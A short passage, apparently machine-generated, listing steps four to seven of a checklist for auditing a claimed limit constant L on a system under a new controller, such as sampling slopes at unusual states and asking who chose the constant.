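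4. Ask what will keep the system within those states under its new controller, not just what kept it there in the past.
5. Sample some slopes, starting with unusual states. A single slope above L is enough to reject the constant.
6. Ask who chose the constant, when, and whether they already knew which value would pass.
7. Work out how much useful activity the limit permits. If it permits almost none, expect someone to ask for a smaller constant.
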